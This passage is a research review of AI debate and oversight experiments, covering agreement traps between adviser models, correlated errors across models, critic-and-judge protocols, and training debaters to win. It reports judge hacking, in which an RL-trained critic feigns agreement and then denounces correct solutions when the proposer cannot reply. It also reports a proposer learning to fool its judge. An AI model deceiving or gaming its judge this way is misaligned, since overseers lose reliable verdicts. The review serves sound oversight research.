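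In one transcript, the debaters come close to agreeing on a wrong answer before they agree on the right one. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result from a list. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o starts with 6 and Claude with 3/7. After reading each other's reasoning, they both switch, and then they both switch back. In the third turn GPT-4o switches again, while Claude keeps 3/7 and points out that GPT-4o's solution, 3 × 7 + 3, uses only three of the four numbers. They now agree, and the judge accepts 3/7. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, when Claude switched to 6, they would have agreed on 6 and stopped before Claude noticed the mistake.

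### What the judges gained

Jiang and colleagues compared Disagreement Resolution with a debate in which each adviser had to defend its first answer, and with a setup in which the judge read arguments from two advisers who never interacted. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over benchmarks and judges. The last column shows how often the better adviser's first answer was right.

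| Advisers | Judge alone | Separate advisers | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Better adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Overall | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, benchmark and judge. Overall, though, a judge would have done even better by always taking the better adviser's first answer. When the advisers were GPT-4o and Claude, judges scored about 8 percentage points lower after the advisers talked than if they had simply taken Claude's first answer. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi, judges scored about 3 points higher than if they had taken the better adviser's first answer.

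A judge may not know which adviser is better, so Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each adviser started out right about half the time. A judge who always trusted the same adviser would then be right about 50 percent of the time. On GPQA, the judges scored between 66 and 77 percent with Disagreement Resolution, which is the best evidence in the study that the exchange itself can help judges find the right answer. On HLE, however, GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer only about 35 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random between the two original answers.

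Both pairs of advisers reached a consensus in at least 96 percent of cases. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to check whether the shared reasoning was sound, but it adopted the consensus in 605 of 607 cases, including cases that ended in an agreement trap. On HLE, roughly six in ten exchanges between GPT-4o and Claude ended in such a trap.

With this pair of advisers, Disagreement Resolution did 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but about 3 points worse for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from watching the advisers argue.

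### What it means when an adviser gives way

In Disagreement Resolution, the advisers share a goal, and neither loses anything by giving way. A concession in a competitive debate is credible because the debater loses by making it, and that reason doesn't apply to the advisers' assent.

Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each adviser kept or changed a right or a wrong answer. These rates follow from their figures:

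| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so its changes were no evidence that the other adviser was right. Kimi's changes were some evidence, since it gave up wrong answers nearly twice as often as right ones.

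The advisers' stated confidence did little to show whether they were right. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75 percent and graded it with the Brier score, in which lower is better. GLM-4.6 scored 0.068 when it moved to the right answer and 0.549 when it abandoned the right answer. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.0625 and 0.5625, so GLM-4.6 seems to have been highly confident nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues conclude instead that models are better calibrated when they move toward the truth.

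### What the protocol takes for granted

Jiang and colleagues also prove that sufficiently weak judges do at least as well with Disagreement Resolution as with debate, if the advisers are well enough calibrated. The theorem assumes that the judge almost always accepts a consensus. Let T be the probability of a truth consensus, A that of an agreement trap and D that of continued disagreement, where T + A + D = 1. A judge who knows nothing about the subject accepts any consensus and otherwise guesses between the two answers, so is right with probability T + D/2. In a debate the advisers always disagree, so the same judge is right half the time. This judge therefore does better with Disagreement Resolution when T + D/2 > ½, which simplifies to T > A.

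The theorem therefore shows that a judge who is going to accept agreement anyway benefits if the advisers converge on the truth more often than on error, but it doesn't give the judge a reason to accept agreement. Calibration is supposed to ensure that they converge on the truth more often, through the bound T ≥ 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of the two advisers' Brier scores. On the scale used in the experiment, β can't be lower than 0.0625, so the bound never guarantees a truth consensus in more than half of all cases. Evidence that T exceeds A has to come from the experiments, and on HLE, A exceeded T for GPT-4o and Claude.

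The protocol also assumes that both advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, whereas the guarantees for refereed computation hold if only one party is honest. A dishonest adviser paired with GPT-4o would probably only have to keep its answer until GPT-4o agreed. When Jiang and colleagues told one adviser to win the other's agreement as quickly as possible, the number of correct verdicts on 126 GPQA questions changed by at most one. This is mildly reassuring, but a model prompted to seek quick agreement is a weak substitute for one that is trying to deceive.

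The choice of questions matters most for the value of assent. On every question, one adviser started with the right answer, but in ordinary use nobody could know that this was so. The experiment left out all questions on which both advisers gave the same wrong answer from the start. On those questions there is no crux to find, and the judge receives a consensus without any exchange.

### How much agreement is worth

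How dangerous those cases are depends on how often two debaters make the same mistake. Suppose Alice and Bob answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. They therefore agree on 68 percent of questions, and when they agree, they are right 64/68, or about 94 percent, of the time.

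Now suppose that a single draw decides both of their answers on half the questions, and that they answer the rest independently. They are then both right on 72 percent of questions and both wrong on 12 percent.

| Questions decided by a single draw | Alice and Bob agree | Their shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 84% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

The more often Alice and Bob depend on the same draw, the more often they agree and the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. If they always share a draw, Bob's answer adds nothing to Alice's. In this model, the share of questions decided by a single draw equals the correlation between Alice's and Bob's errors, so a measured correlation can be used as an estimate of that share.

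### How often models make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations for models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Under the model above, two judges with 92 percent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56 would be right about 95 percent of the time when they agreed. If their errors were independent, they would be right over 99 percent of the time when they agreed.

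Hossain and colleagues convert correlations into an effective number of judges with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 judges. By the same formula, two debaters with a correlation of 0.56 would count as about 1.3 debaters.

Choosing a debater from another company may not help much, since frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with each other. The errors of a frontier model and a smaller open model had a correlation of only 0.07. A weaker opponent's errors would therefore be more independent, but it would probably also miss errors that a stronger one could find.

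When questions have more than two options, two models can both be wrong without agreeing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right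 answer.

Judging whether one statement follows from another is closer to what debaters do when they let a step pass. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli estimates that such differences in difficulty between pairs explain only a small part of the shortfall.

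*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were also correlated, at 0.77 on average. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than process reward models, which grade each step. It also defines a *shared-error floor*, the probability that all the models agree on the same wrong answer. No method that uses only agreement can detect those errors.

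These studies measure how models answer or judge on their own, not how well they find faults in another model's argument. A model that would make a certain mistake itself might still notice it in an opponent's argument if it had a reason to look. Correlated answers are therefore a reason for caution about treating a debater's silence as evidence that an argument is sound, but they don't directly measure how strong that evidence is.

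### Discussion compared with voting

Engineers often use the term "multi-agent debate" for a discussion in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A majority vote then decides the final answer. No separate judge takes part, and no model gains by refusing to agree.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures how much discussion adds to voting. Over seven benchmarks, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.1 percent accuracy. Five copies that voted without discussion averaged 76.9 percent, while the best version with discussion averaged 73.8 percent. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 percent, in the same order. Discussion sometimes helped, for example on medical questions when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

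Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model that treats each participant's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose a participant's urn has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that the participant gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. The participant reads five answers from participants with the same belief and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five new balls are for the right answer, so the share of right balls stays at 60 percent. In general, discussion leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

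The urns record the others' answers but not their reasons. The theorem therefore assumes that arguments have no effect of their own, so it can't show that good arguments are useless. The experiments do suggest that small models behave much as if this assumption were true.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reasons from other causes of a changed answer. They took 1,040 questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and had each copy answer again under three conditions. In one condition, each copy reconsidered its answer without seeing the others' answers, and it changed its mind 37 percent of the time. GPT-4o was also one of the advisers in Disagreement Resolution, so some of its switches there may have had nothing to do with the other adviser's argument.

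In the second condition, the copies saw one another's answers but no reasons. Of the copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29.3 percent switched to another copy's answer. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In the third condition, the copies also saw reasons, and 487 that had kept their answer until then switched. These switches produced slightly more new errors (166) than corrections (146).

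The outcome depended heavily on what the other copies believed. After controlling for how many others supported each side, Hao and colleagues found that when at least one copy in the group had the right answer, wrong copies switched to it more often than right copies switched to a wrong one. But exchanging reasons didn't make the group's majority vote more accurate. Across all 4,900 questions in the sample, the vote was right 77.35 percent of the time both after full discussion and after each copy had reconsidered alone, and the discussion used 57 percent more text.

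### Compromise and conformity

When answers come in degrees, a group can also agree on something that nobody believed at the start. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck. One model in each team had the experts' reasoning for each item. The teams' rankings contained over 50 percent more error than that model's own, even when the other members knew which model was the expert. The other members tended to propose a position halfway between its view and theirs instead of deferring to it. In a similar task set on the moon, teams that compromised more did worse.

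Pappu and colleagues reported a loss of up to 41.1 percent on standard benchmarks, measured against an ideal group that always picks a member who knows the answer. The loss was smaller when measured against the teams' best member. On HLE, the ideal group would have scored 47.5 percent, while the teams scored 28 percent, only one point below their best member. When the teams learned which member was strongest on each question, they scored 36 percent, higher than any single member.

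Compromise also helped protect the team's result, which hardly suffered when one member had instructions to sabotage the ranking. Averaging everyone's views limits both the damage a dishonest member can do and what an expert can contribute.

A model can even agree with a group while still carrying out the reasoning that led to its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* using questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" To answer Madrid, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody mentions. After a model had answered such a question correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the group's answer 8 percent of the time, Gemma-4-E4B-it 25 percent, Qwen3.6-27B 39 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 90 percent.

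Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity with a method that estimates which words that activity is leading toward. When they gave in, both Qwen models and Gemma still represented the middle step of their original answer more strongly than an unrelated alternative. Llama showed almost no trace of its middle step until Ni and Zou hid its earlier answer. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles complains that Polus granted a premise only because he was ashamed to say what he thought. A judge who counts models' agreements faces a similar problem, because some agreements may not reflect what the models have worked out.

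A model can represent a step without believing the answer it leads to. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the middle step, the Qwen models returned to some of their original answers, but Gemma and Llama did not. The scripted participants also only repeated one sentence, which is a poor imitation of an argument.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8 to 89 percent, even though the other participants said exactly the same things. A debate protocol that shortens or omits earlier turns could therefore make its debaters agree much more often without giving them any new reason to.

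## Experiments in which debaters must oppose each other before a weaker judge

The advisers in Disagreement Resolution lose nothing by conceding, but a debater who must defend a fixed answer loses points. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge ends by assigning a probability *p* to a debater's answer being right, and that debater scores log₂ *p*. If a concession lowers the judge's probability from 50 percent to 10 percent, the debater's score falls from −1 to about −3.3. This penalty makes a concession credible, but it also gives debaters a reason to keep defending an answer after they realize it is wrong.

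### Stories the judge could not read

The earliest experiments used human debaters and science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 writers argue for right and wrong answers to questions about the stories, with up to three quotations per argument. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story, long enough to search it but not to read it. Quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments brought no clear further gain. The two sides wrote independently, so neither could refute or accept anything the other said.

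A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counterarguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges with the story and quotations chose the right answer 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for those who also read the arguments and counterarguments. This difference could easily be due to chance.

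In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. With human debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in consultancy, although the debaters revealed only about 3.5 percent of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the humans, judges were right 78 percent of the time in debate and 80 percent in consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted much less than the humans and often repeated its quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

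In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues, who also hid the text from the judge, found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that selecting debaters for persuasiveness helped them further. The same year, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

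A quotation from a hidden story gives the judge a reason that doesn't depend on either debater's word. One question in the two-turn study asks what the machine flying an alien ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. One debater quotes the machine saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, which shows any judge that the ship has masters.

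The same debater also claims that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can prove. The judge can't see the story and has to rely on the other debater, who has read it. That debater could win by quoting a mention of bounty hunters, but offers only "context clues". The failure to quote one is good evidence that the story has none, for the same reason that Bob's unrevealed pixel was good evidence in the photograph game.

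Michael and colleagues saw signs that judges reasoned in this way. Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters, yet their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more reliable when an opponent cannot refute it, so a debater needs fewer quotations to support it. But silence sometimes misled the judges. In 21 percent of the human debates they got wrong, the honest debater had not responded to the other side.

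These experiments therefore show that debaters can reveal evidence, and that an opponent's silence can be further evidence. We learn little from them about whether a judge can accept a difficult step from the debaters. Once a judge has read the right passage, the remaining reasoning is usually easy, so the judge can share the debaters' reason for the answer. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

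### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and only has to decide whether the answer is correct. Their debates work as follows:

1. The proposer solves the problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. Both make two rounds of speeches defending their positions, which they can't change.
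4. The judge, a weaker model, rules on the solution.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments, explains that the critic reasons privately before it takes a side, and that both debaters can then see why it chose that side. Both debaters can win, so the critic loses nothing by agreeing, and its agreement is a second opinion rather than a concession.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes correct answers and incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 70 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 is 41 percent because it never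 recognizes a wrong answer.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
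| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The range in the first row reflects two versions of the judge's instructions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as working through the solution, when its verdict was right. For the programming tasks, these rates come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict.

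In the three successful pairings, most of the benefit came from judges accepting wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right answers about as often as before. A critic could give the judge something definite to check, such as an input that made a program fail. When critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad answer rather than invented a fault in a good one. A judge who accepts whatever the critic accepts will therefore repeat most of the critic's mistakes.

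### Checking a critic and deferring to one

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when two conditions hold. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer. The judge must also treat the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than as testimony to summarize.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. In those two, the critics were no better than the judges at classifying answers, and the judges checked less after a critic had spoken. The drop was largest when the judge was given only the critic's first speech. gpt-oss-20B's checking rate fell from 67 percent of cases with only the proposer's solution to 16 percent, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61 to 25 percent. Adding a critic seems to have made these judges more trusting, although the critic gave them no better information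 than they already had.

It is less clear that the missing checks caused debate to fail. In the two unsuccessful pairings, a judge would have gained nothing by copying the critic, or by checking everything the critic said if it was no better at checking than before. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics', so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well as one that checked. Separating the two conditions would require pairing a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check. That judge might well do better on average, but it would have no protection against a deceptive critic.

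Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. The pairings also differ in general ability, and each used a debater and judge from the same developer. A commenter on the same post suggested that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge.

A single critique gave most of the benefit. In 94 to 99 percent of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit on the programming tasks did not come just from more computation. In the 2018 protocol, later speeches were supposed to narrow the dispute to a step the judge could settle. Here they apparently did not, and what the debaters accepted after the first critique made almost no difference to the verdict.

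### People as judges

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had no prior opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers a subject on which people had strong opinions. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

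| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

The difference between debate and consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but for skeptics it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to defend it.

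The consultancies also show that agreement from an adviser who has to argue for an assigned side is weak evidence that the judge is right. When the consultant's side matched what the judge already believed, judges kept their wrong answers almost as often as their right ones (81 percent versus 90 percent).

In 2026 Carro and colleagues tested people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The judges read finished debates of three short turns per side. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but barely changed after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Neither debater had a source that the judge lacked, so the gain is better evidence than the story experiments that arguments themselves can help a person. But the judges who read debates started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended only a little above it.

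Carro and colleagues had to prevent the debaters from agreeing. Developers train models such as Claude to be truthful, so two such models might end up arguing for the same position in different words. Each debater therefore had to reason consistently with its assigned view of the whole subject. This kept the disagreement clear for the judge, but it also made a debater's willingness to agree much less informative.

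Model judges gained less consistently from debate. With no beliefs assigned beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been able to answer many of the questions better without help.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges should agree among themselves. People who discussed a debate in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterward. The researchers also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned the copies conflicting beliefs. Requiring these panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, mainly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer. Voting on separate judgments avoids the pressure to agree. Among human judges, weighting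 each vote by the judge's confidence gave the highest accuracy after debate, 65.3 percent.

### Arguing for a position one doesn't hold

Socrates wanted his partners to say what they believed, but most of these experiments assign each debater a side, so a debater's defense of an answer shows only which side it was assigned. Even a debater assigned the right answer may say things it doesn't believe. Michael and colleagues describe at least one case in which a person defending the right answer lied because it seemed a good way to win.

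Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, compared models' positions with their apparent beliefs. They put moral dilemmas and disputed questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity, to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times, treated the most common answer as the model's belief, and dropped any question if rewording it changed any model's answer, which left 145 questions. They acknowledge that the method is weak. A consistent answer may reflect training on what to say rather than anything that deserves to be called a belief.

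The models then chose a side to defend before a judge whose described character conflicted with that belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge would read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favor, but did so much less often when they had no information about the judge. Even a freely chosen position can therefore reflect what a debater expects to persuade the judge. If both debaters make the same guess about the judge, they may agree for a reason unrelated to the question.

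The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and not to play that character. All four models won more often when they argued for positions they had earlier said they believed. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side about 85 percent of the time, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Language models trained on similar data probably agree on many moral questions, so a debater who argued for its own belief would often have been arguing for the judge's too. The questions also had no agreed answers, so a debater's success could not show that its belief was true.

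A second judge, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing which ones matched the model's belief. It tended to rate the arguments against that belief as clearer and more relevant, so a judge can't assume that the better-written case is the sincere one.

Some protocols avoid the question of belief by specifying what silence means. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treats any unanswered argument as conceded. This counts as licensing assent, whatever the silent debater believes. Debaters can also be overconfident, as the title suggests. When a model debates a copy of itself, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, so if both expect to win, at least one is overconfident. A debater that overestimates its case will concede less often than it should.

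### Training debaters to win

These experiments mostly used models as their developers had released them, so debaters could be prompted to win but had not been trained to. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a model debate itself about the same kind of stories, defending the wrong answer half the time, and trained it to give winning speeches. Judges became more accurate, which an earlier attempt at such training had not achieved. The result shows that debaters trained to win can make the truth easier to find. But the training rewarded winning with a false answer as much as winning with a true one, so it gave the debaters no reason to be sincere.

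GDM Alignment trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25, so Bob lost reward by confirming a correct solution. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when the judge graded her without Bob and 77.3 percent when she was graded against an answer key. Her accuracy also stayed high as training continued, whereas without Bob it fell because Alice learned to fool the judge.

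Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he frequently conceded. By the end of training he rarely did, and he behaved the same way as a version of Bob instructed to attack. This was probably not because he couldn't recognize correct solutions, since in a separate experiment that rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's answers correctly, the model learned to do so reasonably well.

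To see how this affects the evidence, suppose that 800 of Alice's 1,000 solutions are correct, and that a trained Bob objects to 95 percent of the correct ones and 99 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob concedes | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| Bob objects | 760 | 198 | 79% |

When Bob concedes, the chance that a solution is correct rises from 80 to 95 percent. But he concedes in only 42 cases out of 1,000. In the rest, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that he objected and has to examine the content of the objection. A higher penalty for conceding can therefore make each concession more informative while leaving the judge with too few of them to rely on.

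Bob's silence about particular steps is also hard to interpret. GDM Alignment limited his critiques to 50 to 150 words because without a limit he wrote at length and won almost every time. With 100 words, he can't contest every doubtful step, so he may leave a step alone only because objecting to it seemed less likely to persuade the judge. In preliminary experiments, allowing the debaters to draw, which might reduce the penalty for honest agreement, worked no better than training without a critic.

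Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, approximated training with less compute by generating several responses and keeping those that the judge rewarded most. Improving the proposer against an unchanging critic worked about as well as improving both. Again, most of the benefit seems to come from the proposer facing criticism rather than from the critic learning to debate better. However, extra rounds of debate helped when the judge began to reward the wrong things.

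In Wells, Velja and colleagues' *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), the critic learned to use assent as a tactic. A proposer and a critic, both based on Qwen3-30B, debated competition mathematics before Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still rose, ending above that of a model trained in consultancy, though these results come from a single training run per setup.

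These rules let the critic dispute points it had already granted. In the refereed computations, a party that had accepted a balance could not dispute it later, and a similar rule would stop this critic from reversing itself. But it would probably also teach the critic never to agree, since it would still lose the reward by agreeing. Wells and colleagues suggest instead penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer exposes a false criticism, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The penalty would give the critic a reason to let a correct solution pass, provided the judge can recognize a false criticism.
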